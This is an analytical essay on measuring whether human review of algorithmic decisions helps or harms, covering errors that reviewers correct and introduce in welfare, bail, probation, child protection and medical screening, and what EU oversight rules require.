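When a reviewer corrects an error, she records the change and her reason for it, so her manager can cite it in the annual report. If she changes a correct output to a wrong one, she leaves the same kind of record, with a reason that sounds sensible, because she was convinced that the output was wrong. The change will look like a correction until somebody checks it against a reference standard.

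Usually nobody checks the reviewer's decision, because review is the last step before it takes effect. The office employs reviewers to look for the algorithm's mistakes but nobody to look for the reviewers' own, so an error that a reviewer introduces has to be discovered some other way.

When a reviewer introduces an error, the person affected is unlikely to reveal it. Suppose the software approves a claimant and a caseworker wrongly refuses her. The refusal letter need not mention that the software had approved her. If she complains that the computer got it wrong, the office may record her complaint as a fault in the algorithm. A fraudster whose flag the caseworker cleared will not complain.

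A wrong override can also prevent the event that would have exposed it. A tax inspector who dismisses a correct flag ends the inquiry that would have shown the flag was correct. If a radiologist dismisses a correct mark on a scan, the patient may fall ill two years later, but by then the patient may be at another hospital, and few people would go back to see what the software had marked. Finding such errors takes a deliberate check, which the managers who run the review would have to pay for and might find embarrassing.

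### What the usual figures leave out

The number of overrides does not show how many were right. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026), a framework for using AI in software security, proposes comparing the override rate with the machine's measured error rate. The reviewer in the 10,000-case office would do very well on this test, because she overrides 4.9% of outputs and the algorithm gets 5% wrong. Yet 190 of her 490 overrides are mistakes, and a reviewer who overrode 500 correct outputs and no wrong ones would match the error rate exactly.

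Ghanem also argues that an operator who never overrides a machine known to make errors is not really reviewing. That may be true of most operators, but when an algorithm is very accurate, a careful reviewer could go weeks without seeing evidence strong enough to make an output more likely wrong than right. She then does best to leave every output alone. A manager who treats a low override rate as a sign of idleness would push her to change more correct outputs.

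The agreement rate has the opposite problem, because a high figure can seem to confirm that the software is good. In the office it is 95.1%, which counts the 200 errors the reviewer missed along with the 9,310 correct outputs she left alone. Agreement between two reviewers is only slightly more informative. If both learned the same wrong reading of a regulation, they will agree on every error that comes from it.

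A catch rate on planted errors is at least measured against known answers. In a guide to human oversight, AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervision agency, recommends a "forced error" mode that makes a system produce deliberate mistakes in a test environment. In one example, the software proposes an amount of aid that does not fit a family's income. Under the guide, an official who spots this and enters the right amount has shown proper vigilance. The example does not test how the official treats cases without errors, so one who distrusted every figure would also pass. Ghanem lists the catch rate on planted errors as a measure of human reviewers but does not add a rate of false objections, although his own test set for checkers includes items without errors.

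The share of appeals that succeed comes closest to measuring wrong decisions, but it covers only those that somebody wants to contest. Suppose a flag leads to refusal, one in five people wrongly refused appeals, one in ten people rightly refused also appeals, and the appeal panel is always right. With the split between misses and false flags used for the harm weights, the algorithm alone would produce 400 wrong refusals and 900 right ones, leading to 170 appeals, of which 47% would succeed. After review, there would be 250 wrong refusals and 860 right ones, leading to 136 appeals, of which 37% would succeed. The office could present this fall as proof that review works. But the number of claims it wrongly paid would have risen from 100 to 140, and none of those claimants would have appealed.

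### Three published figures

Published claims in different fields have the same gap. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) describes a US state that planned to have experienced staff double-check some applications to the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which provides food assistance, before paying them. The programme's payment error rate is the money overpaid or underpaid as a percentage of all benefits. The state projected that the checks would cut that rate by about 25%, based on past errors and estimates of which ones staff could correct. The projection leaves out payments that were right until the second check changed them. It also leaves out households that were wrongly refused, because the payment error rate comes from a sample of households that receive benefits.

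In software security, Ghanem reports that automated systems in the final of a 2025 competition found 54 of 63 planted vulnerabilities, or 86%. He does not say how many times they flagged sound code as vulnerable. The rules forbade human help, but a catch rate is incomplete without a count of false alarms, whether a machine or a person does the checking.

In the study of mouth lesions described earlier, experts found four high-risk lesions that the AI had missed, which matters a great deal to those patients. But the experts' judgement was also the reference standard, so by definition none of their changes to the AI's answers could count as wrong.

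### Models that assume reviewers make no mistakes

Researchers who use mathematical models to plan human review often leave out the errors that reviewers introduce. Muric and Minton (2026), in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, consider software that gives each case a probability of being a "yes". It accepts cases with a high probability, rejects those with a low one, and sends the rest to a person "whom we assume to be perfect". Reviewed cases in the model therefore have no false positives or false negatives.

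Under this assumption, reviewing a case can never do harm. The benefit of review is the chance that the software's answer would have been wrong, which is greatest for a case with a probability of 50%. When the aim is overall accuracy, Muric and Minton therefore advise reviewing the cases nearest 50% until the budget runs out. They find that further review eventually adds minimal benefit.

The table replaces their perfect reviewer with the one from the 10,000-case office, assuming that her rates stay the same whatever the case.

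| Chance that the software's answer is wrong | Errors prevented by reviewing 1,000 such cases, perfect reviewer | Same, with c = 60% and f = 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 290 |
| 20% | 200 | 104 |
| 5% | 50 | 11 |
| 1% | 10 | −14 |

The office should still start with the cases nearest 50%. But it should stop once the chance of an error falls to about 3.2%, even if it has money left, because from there on a real reviewer introduces more errors than they correct. The model shows a small benefit there only because it assumes a perfect reviewer. Muric and Minton state that assumption and say that others can adapt the framework to different aims and costs, so the main danger is using their results to set a review budget without adapting the framework.

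Chohlas-Wood's simulation of food assistance, published in November 2026, allows for reviewers' mistakes, but in only one direction. From October 2027, states with a payment error rate of 6% or more will have to pay part of the cost of benefits. The simulation compares ways of choosing which applications to double-check. One ranks applications by their risk of error, and a reviewer searches selected parts of the riskiest ones. Another uses a language model to flag specific discrepancies, and a third combines the two.

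In the main scenario, a search has a 50% chance of correcting the errors in the part of the case it covers, and checking a real flag has an 80% chance. When a check fails, the error stays. One flag in five is false, but a false flag takes the reviewer five minutes to check and never leads her to change a correct payment. Chohlas-Wood tests many other assumptions, including success rates from 60% to 100% for flags and up to 90% for searches, but the false override rate is zero in all of them.

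The combined method brings 26 of the 27 states and other jurisdictions at or above the threshold below it. Risk ranking alone does this for 25, and where both succeed, its typical cost is about seven times as high. Allowing for the errors reviewers introduce would probably widen the combined method's advantage but weaken the totals for both. Of 100 flags, 80 are real, and reviewers correct 64 of those errors. Even if they wrongly acted on a quarter of the 20 false flags, they would introduce only five errors, offsetting about a twelfth of the benefit. The searches used in risk ranking cover far more correct information. If one search in ten involved a real error, 1,000 searches would correct 50 errors, and a false override rate of 2% would introduce 18, offsetting over a third of the benefit.

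This rough sum counts errors rather than dollars, and it ignores that the reviewer sends the case back to the original caseworker, who might notice a mistaken correction. But some margins are thin. The District of Columbia, the only jurisdiction that the combined method leaves above the threshold, needed to eliminate 57% of its error dollars and eliminated only 55%. Other places might also fall short if reviewers sometimes introduced payment errors.

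The states are unusually well placed to count the errors that reviewers correct and the errors they introduce. Every month their auditors take a random sample of households that receive benefits, re-interview them and work out the correct payment. A state that kept the caseworker's original figure as well as the reviewed one could compare both with the auditor's. Few sampled cases would have been through review, so the count would build up slowly. Wrongly refused households would need a separate sample. Chohlas-Wood recommends that real trials measure delays, paperwork and whether households get the correct amount, as well as error rates.

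### How counting changed cases can understate review

The missing figures discussed so far all make review look better than it is, but counting only corrected and introduced errors can also make it look worse, because the count omits errors that review prevents. A supplier who knows that caseworkers will examine its software's decisions may test the software more thoroughly. Staff may enter data more carefully, and dishonest applicants may not apply. A reviewer who spots a pattern and has the whole system stopped may prevent hundreds of errors in cases she never reviewed.

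The food assistance audits show how this might work. Auditors examine only a sample of households, so the errors they find are a tiny part of the total. But because a high error rate will soon cost states money, states are improving staff training, clarifying instructions for applicants and modernising their computer systems, which should also help households that no auditor visits. The parallel is imperfect because the auditors check a state's work as a whole and the states are responding largely to a financial penalty. The same pressure has led some states to consider restricting eligibility or leaving the programme.

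Builders can also become less careful if they expect reviewers to catch their mistakes. The Global Privacy Assembly (2025), the international body of privacy regulators, raised this concern in a resolution warning that human oversight is not an adequate remedy for a fundamentally flawed AI system. The tennis umpires described earlier knew they would be checked, but their overall error rate fell by an amount that could have been luck, so even people who expect review may improve only slightly.

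Whether the indirect effect is large enough to matter depends on how often the algorithm would have been wrong if nobody had expected review. If its error rate would have been 6% instead of 5%, the office would have had 600 errors without review. It had 390 with review, so review prevented 210 errors rather than 110. With the better algorithm, the reviewers' changes raised the number of errors from 200 to 276. Review therefore did harm overall unless the prospect of it had lowered the algorithm's error rate from at least 2.76% to 2%.

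To show this, an agency would have to compare how often algorithms' original outputs are wrong where people expect review and where they don't. For data entry, it could randomly choose which offices will have review, announce the choice in advance, and check a random sample of records from each office. For the software, it would need several suppliers or separately built models, because a single algorithm would be the same in every office. A before-and-after comparison would be easier but weaker, since software tends to improve anyway. A log linking each repair to the override that prompted it would also help.

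Such a trial should include a third group where auditors check a random sample of decisions afterwards but cannot change them. If outputs improve as much in that group as under full review, the agency can get the improvement without the errors that reviewers introduce.

### What the law and regulators ask for

None of the European rules and guidance described here requires an organisation to count the errors its reviewers introduce. The best known, Article 14 of the EU's AI Act (European Commission, *Article 14*), requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk AI systems, and that they can understand a system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. Reviewers must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, but no matching provision covers reviewers who override correct outputs.

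Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Nobody may act on an identification unless at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although EU or national law can lift this rule for police, migration and border control where it would be disproportionate. Suppose each reviewer accepts 20% of false matches and rejects 5% of genuine ones. If their mistakes are independent, requiring both to confirm a match means that only 4% of false matches are accepted, but nearly 10% of genuine ones are rejected. That may be worthwhile when the alternative is a wrongful arrest, but the Article does not require anyone to measure how many genuine matches are rejected.

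These duties do not yet apply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI and dated 8 July 2026, amended the Act, partly because technical standards were late. According to the timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, the rules for high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028. By October 2026 the EU had published only one of the planned standards, on quality management. The standard on logging and human oversight is unfinished, so its drafters could still include a count of introduced errors.

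Organisations that use high-risk systems also have duties, which Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues (2026) describe for hospitals in *The EU AI Act*. They must assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor how it runs and keep logs. Good logs would contain much of the information needed to count both the errors doctors correct and the errors they introduce, but a hospital can keep logs without working out how often its doctors were wrong to override the system.

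While the Act was still a draft, Walter (2023) made a more demanding proposal in a policy brief, *Human Oversight Done Right*. He identified both errors that a reviewer can make and recommended mandatory tests comparing outcomes with and without human oversight. He said the law should limit or prohibit oversight that did not prevent harm or made it worse. Article 14 contains no such test. According to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, a 2025 paper, regulators may struggle partly because traditional methods of compliance testing cannot easily assess whether oversight is effective.

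Regulators read Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, which covers decisions made solely by automated means, more strictly than its wording alone would suggest. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, by the Spanish data protection authority (AEPD), quotes EU guidelines under which an organisation cannot avoid the Article by "fabricating human involvement". A decision still counts as automated if staff routinely apply the software's result without any real influence on it. In guidance published in July 2025, the Dutch authority asks human assessors to consider all relevant factors, including those the algorithm ignores, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*.

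This approach protects people from reviewers who approve decisions without checking them, but it gives an organisation a reason to publish its override rate without giving it one to find out how many of the overrides were mistakes.

The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, comes closest to asking for a count of both the errors reviewers correct and the errors they introduce. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) defines effective oversight as human involvement with a "tangible, positive impact on outcomes" and warns against assuming that people and machines together always do better. An organisation can't show a positive impact in that sense without subtracting the errors its reviewers introduce from those they correct.

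The regulator's later advice on what to measure is less clear. EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), a voluntary self-assessment, suggests "error detection rate, override frequency" as indicators. It also includes measuring how oversight affects the quality of decisions, which an institution could interpret as covering introduced errors. The checklist recommends recording and analysing every override, and auditing a sample of decisions that includes both positive and negative outcomes. AESIA adds that the system should record both the action it proposed and the one the person took. An institution that did all this, and judged the sampled decisions against a reference standard, would have nearly everything it needs for a full count of corrected and introduced errors.

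### A reporting template

The template below is filled in for the 10,000-case office at an algorithm error rate of 5%. Corrections and introduced errors have separate lines because the total can stay steady while people catch fewer errors, as happened in the study of AI safety tasks described earlier.

| Item | Entry for the 10,000-case office |
|---|---|
| Cases reviewed, and what would have happened without review | 10,000; the algorithm's output would have taken effect |
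| Reference standard | A panel that saw neither the output nor the final decision |
| Errors by the algorithm alone | 500 (100 misses, 400 false flags) |
| Corrections | 300 (20 misses, 280 false flags) |
| Introduced errors | 190 (60 misses, 130 false flags) |
| Missed errors | 200 (80 misses, 120 false flags) |
| Errors in final decisions | 390 (140 misses, 250 false flags) |
| Net errors prevented | 110, with a 95% interval of 67 to 153 |
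| Break-even harm ratio | Review does net harm if a miss is more than 3.75 times as bad as a false flag |
| Cases outside the main tally | Numbers of undetermined cases, overrides required by a rule, and overrides for another aim |
| Effect of expected review on the algorithm's own error rate | Not measured |

The summary of such a report could read, "Without review, the algorithm would have made 500 errors in 10,000 cases. Reviewers corrected 300 of them and introduced 190 others, leaving 390 errors, or 22% fewer." An office that has not checked its overrides cannot write that, and it should not assume that reviewers introduced no errors. It can write, "Reviewers changed 490 decisions. We do not yet know how many of those changes were right."

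## What studies of overrides have found in courts, welfare, medicine and elsewhere

Few organisations publish an account as full as the template. Most evidence on real overrides comes from researchers who have reconstructed part of such an account from court files, case records or experiments, and none of them could complete it.

### Bail judges in an American city

American bail judges decide whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied judges in a large mid-Atlantic city that was among the first in the country to give judges an algorithm's assessment of each defendant's risk. The law there lets judges consider only the risk of misconduct, meaning missing court or being arrested for a new crime, so it is fairly clear what counts as an error.

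A judge may override the algorithm because she wants to release more or fewer people than it recommends, or because she disagrees with it about which people are risky. Only the second kind of disagreement tests her skill. To isolate it, the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For example, they compared a judge who releases 70% of defendants with an algorithm that releases the 70% with the lowest risk scores. Whichever has less misconduct among the people released is better at judging which defendants are risky.

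This runs into the selective labels problem, because some of the people the algorithm would have released were in jail. The city assigns cases to judges almost at random, so strict and lenient judges see similar defendants. Among defendants below a given risk score, the researchers measured how misconduct changed from stricter to more lenient judges, then extended the trend to estimate the misconduct rate if a judge had released everyone in the group, as the algorithm would have. They repeated the calculation at many cut-offs to match every judge's release rate.

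On average, overrides raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%, which means about 24 more people missed court or faced a new arrest for every 1,000 released. Because the judge and the algorithm release the same number of people, 24 others who would have done neither were jailed in their place. The average judge's overrides therefore added errors of both kinds, and would not be worthwhile however the two harms were weighted.

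Judges varied widely around this average. About 90% did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70% would have had less misconduct if they had chosen their overrides at random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm. Angelova and colleagues repeat the 90% and 10% figures in the abstract of the 2025 *Review of Economic Studies* version, while the 2.4-point figure comes from the 2023 working paper.

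These results depend on the extended trend being right and on judges having no other legitimate aim. The findings were similar when the researchers tried several ways of extending the trend and several definitions of misconduct, and when they looked separately at defendants of different races, ages and education levels. But they cover only one city, one algorithm and, according to *Man and machine*, 62 judges.

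### What set the better judges apart

This 10% of judges would be hard to identify in advance. They were spread evenly across strict and lenient judges and resembled their colleagues in demographics, politics and years of experience. The one notable difference was that they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. They also overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, and for defendants who looked much the same on paper, so a court manager could not identify them from their override rates.

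The skilled judges seem to have differed from the others in how they used facts that the algorithm lacked. The researchers trained a second model to imitate the judges' decisions from the recorded data alone. A judge who learns something useful in the courtroom should do better than her imitation. The skilled judges did better than their imitations and the others did worse, which suggests that much of what the others took from the hearing was noise.

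The less skilled judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicts little, and too little to aggravating factors, which predict a lot. They set money bail more often, while the skilled judges more often required addiction treatment or counselling. After hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for serious violence while on release, the less skilled judges jailed more low-risk people, with no detectable change in misconduct among those they released.

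The researchers also asked the judges what mattered to them when they set money bail. The less skilled judges put far more weight on demographic factors such as race, and the skilled ones on mental health, drug use and financial resources. All of this is suggestive at best, since the skilled group, 10% of 62 judges, is about six people.

### A trial in which the algorithm did worse

Ben-Michael and colleagues applied the method described earlier to a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, and reached an apparently opposite conclusion. Judges there choose between cash bail and a *signature bond*, which requires no deposit. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) scores a defendant's risk from age and criminal history, and a formula turns the scores into a recommendation for one or the other. The trial randomised whether the judge saw the recommendation in 1,891 first-arrest cases.

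Judges went against the PSA's recommendation in roughly three in ten cases, usually to be more lenient. Seeing the recommendation made them agree with it 5.6 percentage points more often, but did not measurably change their error rate or how often they correctly overrode a recommendation of cash bail.

Following the PSA in every case would have put cash bail on significantly more people who would not have committed a new crime if released. The method gives only upper and lower limits for this comparison, but these favoured the judge whenever a needless cash bail is considered at least 1.78 times as bad as a missed rearrest. The data were inconclusive at lower ratios and did not favour the algorithm alone at any ratio between 0.01 and 100. Llama 3, an older language model, was also harsher than the judge when given the same facts.

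### How both bail studies can be right

The trial tested the PSA with its built-in threshold, which is stricter than the judges were. Angelova and colleagues adjusted the algorithm's threshold so that it released as many people as each judge did. An algorithm can do worse than judges in the first comparison and better in the second. Suppose, for example, that 250 of 1,000 defendants would be rearrested if released without bail.

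| | People given bail | Needless bail | Missed rearrests | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 200 | 130 | 180 | 310 |
| Algorithm at its own threshold | 400 | 260 | 110 | 370 |
| Algorithm at the judge's rate | 200 | 120 | 170 | 290 |

At its own threshold, the algorithm makes 60 more errors than the judge, nearly all of them because it sets bail for twice as many people. When limited to 200 people, it selects slightly better than she does and makes 20 fewer errors. A county that kept the algorithm's threshold would be right to prefer the judge, but one that could change it might not be.

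The example shows only that the two findings are compatible. The trial did not test the PSA at the judges' own rate of cash bail, so nobody knows whether it would have outperformed them at that rate. The two places used different algorithms. The trial did not compare judges with one another, so its judges may have resembled the skilled 10%. The analysis covers only about 40% of the cases in the trial, and the researchers ask readers to treat it as an illustration of their method, not as the final result.

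The trial suggests a recommendation might help when the risk scores are fairly high and the PSA has also flagged a risk of violence. Showing it only in those cases was the best rule the researchers could find, and the gain was small, about one fewer error per 100 cases.

A third American court study, in Virginia, found that judges' overrides changed the mix of errors. An algorithm there recommends which offenders could safely avoid prison. *Man and machine* describes work by Stevenson and Doleac, who found that judges departed from the algorithm's recommendations to favour some people based on their age, marriage or employment, and gave Black offenders longer sentences. Following the algorithm every time would have meant less prison and slightly more reoffending, so whether the overrides did net harm depends on how much prison one would accept to prevent a crime. The reoffending estimate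 is weaker than those from the bail studies because it assumes that people in prison would have reoffended at the same rate as released people with the same score, when judges may have imprisoned the riskier ones.

### Probation officers who raise the risk level

Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues (2020), in *Risk Assessment Overrides*, studied 259,571 people under supervision in the American federal system between 2012 and 2017. The Post Conviction Risk Assessment (PCRA) uses 15 facts to put each person at one of four risk levels, which determine how closely officers supervise them. Officers can change the level if a superior approves. They did so for 10.6% of people, and about 99% of the changes raised the level.

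The researchers then used the *AUC* to compare how well the old and new levels predicted who would be rearrested within two years. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen person who was rearrested had a higher risk level than a randomly chosen person who was not, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Among the people whose level officers had changed, the AUC was 0.67 for the PCRA's levels and 0.56 for the officers' levels.

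Much of that fall comes from people convicted of sex offences, whom a policy allowed officers to move up regardless of their score. Officers put 93% of them in the top level. Because nearly all of them had the same label, it couldn't be used to rank them by risk, and the AUC fell to 0.51. Such overrides are more like applying a rule than judging a case. They also aim mainly to prevent new sex offences, whereas the study counted rearrests of every kind.

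The 13,228 *discretionary* overrides, for which an officer had to write a justification, are a fairer test. Among these, the AUC fell from 0.67 to 0.63.

| Risk level | Rearrest rate, PCRA's levels | Rearrest rate, officers' levels | People, PCRA's levels | People, officers' levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 7.4% | 9.7% | 6,851 | 175 |
| Low/moderate | 20.6% | 7.6% | 4,426 | 5,169 |
| Moderate | 29.3% | 18.1% | 1,919 | 3,731 |
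| High | 18.8% | 21.7% | 32 | 4,153 |

Excluding the tiny groups, rearrest rates ranged from 7% to 29% across the PCRA's risk levels, but only from about 8% to 22% across the levels officers assigned. One reason may be that officers counted the same facts twice. Their most common justification for an override, given in a quarter of cases, was drug or alcohol abuse, which the PCRA already includes.

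Closer supervision might explain the result. Suppose officers were right that a person was riskier than the score suggested, and prevented a crime by watching that person more closely. The records would show a high-risk label and no arrest, so the correct override would look like a mistake.

Cohen and colleagues reject this explanation because the overall rearrest rate was 15.0% under both sets of labels. But the two rates had to match, whatever supervision did, because they count the same people and the same arrests. A comparison with similar people whose level nobody had changed does not rule it out either. People with overrides had almost 60% lower odds of rearrest than others at the same final level, as would be expected if officers had overestimated their risk, but also if supervision had reduced it.

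The size of the effect supervision would need to have had is a better reason for doubt. Officers moved most of the low-risk people in the table up one level, and 7.4% of the low-risk group were rearrested. If these people had belonged in the low/moderate group, where 20.6% were rearrested, supervision would have had to prevent nearly two thirds of their arrests. An earlier study of 58,524 people in the same system also found that people with overrides were rearrested about as often as others with the same original risk level. If the officers had been right about them, supervision would have had to cancel out the extra risk almost exactly.

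A smaller effect of supervision is quite possible and could explain some of the modest fall from 0.67 to 0.63. To settle this, researchers would need a group of people whom officers wanted to move up but who were kept at their original level, at random if possible.

Canadian studies that Cohen and colleagues review also found that overrides made predictions worse. In one, officers lowered the risk level in 144 cases and raised it in 93, and the AUC still fell. A study of 11,008 young people in Ohio found a decline small enough to be due to chance.

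### Call workers and a faulty child welfare score

The best evidence that reviewers can catch an algorithm's mistakes comes from an accident in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where workers on a child protection hotline decide which calls to investigate. Since August 2016, software has scored each call from 1 to 20 for the risk that the child will be taken into care or be the subject of another call. The highest-risk calls are labelled "mandatory", and workers need a supervisor's approval to turn one away.

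For more than a year, a fault made the software read some of a family's records as zeros, so workers sometimes saw scores that were too low or too high. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) later recalculated the scores and compared them with the scores workers had seen and what they had done.

Call workers investigated 66% of all calls labelled mandatory, but only 57% of those labelled mandatory by mistake. They did even better when scores were too low. Among calls showing a score from 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher and about 30% of the rest. Social workers who then visited the families offered services in more than half of the underestimated cases and in 15% of the others, so the call workers' concern seems to have been justified.

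Of the calls that should have been labeled mandatory, 71% were investigated, and the rate was about the same whatever score was shown. Judged against the corrected labels, workers overrode 43% of wrong mandatory labels and roughly 29% of right ones. At those rates, overrides reduce errors only if more than about 40% of the mandatory labels are wrong.

That sum is too harsh on the workers, however, because the corrected score is still only a prediction, and a worker may have good reason to turn away a high-risk call, such as a recent investigation of the same family. The county also investigates only as many calls as its staff can handle, which was about 45% both before and after the software was introduced. The figures show that workers could tell wrong labels from right ones to some degree, but not whether their overrides were correct.

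The fault was also unusually easy to catch. Workers could still open the records that the software had misread, and they had learned the job without a score. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that both helped, and wonder whether staff hired after the software arrived would do as well. A worker who sees that a family has a long history of contact with the agency has reason to distrust a score that doesn't reflect it, but she has no such advantage when the software reads the records correctly and still predicts wrongly.

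The paper also mentions a study of miscalculated sentencing recommendations in Maryland, where judges tended to discount recommendations that were too high but were more likely to follow ones that were too low for violent offences.

### Radiologists and breast screening in Germany

The errors that reviewers correct and those they introduce should be easiest to count in medicine, because a biopsy can show whether a suspicious finding was cancer. The largest relevant study is PRAIM, reported in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025). It covers 461,818 women screened at 12 German sites, 260,739 of them with AI support.

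Two radiologists read each woman's images, and if either radiologist finds them suspicious, a conference of radiologists decides whether to recall her for more tests. The AI marked some images as "normal". It also raised an alert when a radiologist had judged an image harmless but the AI had rated it highly suspicious. The radiologist could accept or reject the alert.

| What the radiologists did | Cases | Cancer found | No cancer found |
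|---|---|---|---|
| Recalled a woman whose images the AI had marked normal | 1,905 | 20 | 1,885 |
| Rejected an AI alert | 1,156 | Unknown | Unknown |

In the first row, the radiologists corrected 20 of the AI's errors and introduced 1,885, or about 94 needless recalls for each cancer they caught. The AI group as a whole had about six needless recalls per cancer. Someone who thinks a missed cancer is more than 94 times as bad as a needless recall would still want a person to read these images. That view is not absurd, though some of the 20 cancers might never have harmed the women who had them.

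The second row combines the cancers that AI flagged and radiologists dismissed with the false alarms they removed, and the study can't separate the two. Rejected alerts did not lead to recalls, so only later diagnoses, in the months or years before the next screening, would show which rejections were mistakes. Of the 1,077 accepted alerts, 204 (19%) led to a cancer diagnosis. The rate among rejected alerts was probably lower, since the radiologists had looked again and seen nothing. But if missing a cancer is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the rejections would have done net harm if more than 55 of the 1,156 women, about 5%, had cancer.

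Among women whose images an AI had marked as normal, radiologists who did not use the AI, and so did not see the label, found 25 cancers in 107,164 women (23 per 100,000). Radiologists who used the AI found 20 in 154,891 (13 per 100,000). The label may have led some radiologists to look less carefully, as automation bias would predict. Those using the AI spent a median of 16 seconds on images marked as normal and 30 seconds on unmarked ones. But the numbers are small enough that the difference could plausibly be due to chance, and radiologists chose when to use the AI, so the two groups of women may have differed.

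Screening with AI found 17.6% more cancers and recalled 2.5% fewer women than screening without it. Eisemann and colleagues also estimated that if nobody had read the images marked normal, screening with AI would have found 16.7% more cancers and recalled 15% fewer women. Human review of those images therefore added very little detection and a good many recalls. The estimate can't include cancers that both the AI and the radiologists missed.

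*Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading* (Ng, Oberije and colleagues, 2023) describes a Hungarian programme that used AI as an additional reader after the usual two radiologists and sent the cases it flagged to a further human review. This process found cancers that the two radiologists had missed. It is only indirect evidence of how often radiologists would reject an AI flag, because the first two worked without AI.

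### Doctors working with a failing AI, and with a very good one

Reviewers matter most when the software breaks down. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (November 2026), Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues report a randomised controlled study in which 48 physicians classified heart sounds with the help of an AI that became less reliable as the study went on.

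The reviewers' diagnoses got worse as the AI's performance declined, even when they had to record their own classification before seeing the AI's, and even when they performed better than the AI on their own. Their confidence in themselves fell faster than their trust in the AI.

Like the face recognition study, this suggests that a reviewer's correction rate can fall when the algorithm changes. Here the physicians may also have lost faith in their own judgement. An office that expects its staff to catch errors when the algorithm breaks down should therefore not rely on the correction rate measured in normal times. The study is small, however, and physicians classifying sounds in an experiment lack much of what they would know about a real patient.

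When an AI is almost always right, reviewers have few errors to correct. In *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis* (Playford, Brescacin and colleagues, 2026), five cardiologists reported on 200 heart scans with and without AI. An expert panel judged that 100 of the scans showed a severe narrowing of the aortic valve, and the AI identified all 100. Any change a reviewer made to the AI's answer in those cases was therefore an introduced error. Seeing the AI's answers did not improve the cardiologists' rate of diagnosis, but they agreed with one another more, worked faster and improved their referrals for further tests. One of the researchers works for the company Echo IQ. Severe cases made up half the sample, which is very unlike ordinary practice.

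*Clinician Assessment of Laryngeal Disease with Auditory AI before Laryngoscopy* (2026) had clinicians judge throat disease from voice recordings, then showed them an AI's classification and let them change their minds. When clinicians had first disagreed with the AI, they kept their own answer in 70% of cases where the AI was wrong and 61% of cases where it was right. If their own answer were right whenever the AI's was wrong, this would produce fewer errors than always adopting the AI's answer only if the AI was wrong in more than 47% of the disagreements. For a reviewer who kept their answers at random, the threshold would be 50%.

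There were several possible categories of disease, so a clinician who rejected a wrong AI answer may have kept a different wrong one, and the actual results could be worse than reported. The study also had no group that listened again without AI, which would have shown how many clinicians change their minds anyway.

### Harmful advice that reached the patient's file

*From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) collects evidence on what happens to AI advice after a clinician receives it. One example comes from 16 primary-care clinics in Kenya, where a language model advised clinicians during consultations. Independent reviewers found actively harmful recommendations in 115 of 1,469 consultations. The harmful advice appeared in the final notes of 67 of those consultations, so clinicians had kept it out of the other 48, or 42%.

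The figures leave out the good recommendations that clinicians ignored. The same reviewers judged that an existing risk to the patient had been fully dealt with in 118 consultations, which is a benefit of having the advice but doesn't measure how well clinicians filtered it. A later trial with 9,691 patients found no significant difference in treatment failure within 14 days, and its researchers attributed no serious harm to the software.

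Sebin and Karaman Sebin also describe a randomised study in which a deliberately biased AI lowered the diagnostic accuracy of 457 clinicians by 11.3 percentage points. Showing the clinicians which part of an image the AI had based its answer on did not significantly reduce the loss of accuracy, which is consistent with Green's doubts about explanations.

### Hiring managers and prescribing doctors

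Outside courts and hospitals the evidence is thinner. Angelova and colleagues summarise a 2018 study by Hoffman, Kahn and Li, which found that managers who often overrode an algorithm's hiring recommendations made worse hires overall. This is consistent with the bail results, but the study compares managers with one another, and those who override often may be filling jobs that few good candidates want. Also, nobody can observe how the rejected applicants would have worked out.

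They also cite research on doctors who depart from written guidelines, which resemble simple algorithms. Most departures from the guideline for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, were not justified by how patients responded to treatment, and many doctors did no better than chance. But doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other people do, perhaps because they know when a guideline does not fit. If so, some departures reflect knowledge, as with the skilled 10% of bail judges.

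Another study they cite found that algorithmic predictions alone did not make professional radiologists more accurate on average. The radiologists did better only when they also received contextual information about the patient. That fits the success with the faulty scores of the hotline workers, who could look up what the software had missed.

### What the pooled studies add

The newest meta-analysis, from 2026, covers people working with large language models. According to Sebin and Karaman Sebin, it found possible benefits that varied by task, with substantial uncertainty. The 2024 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, described earlier, is more relevant to overrides because it compared people using AI both with people alone and with the AI alone.

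*Man and machine* (2019) pooled 22 observational studies of risk assessment in courts and corrections. Where officials used a risk tool, the odds of incarceration were 37% lower and the odds of reoffending 15% lower. More than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias, and the paper describes the evidence as weak. It compares officials who have a tool with officials who do not, so it does not show whether officials' overrides improved on the tool.

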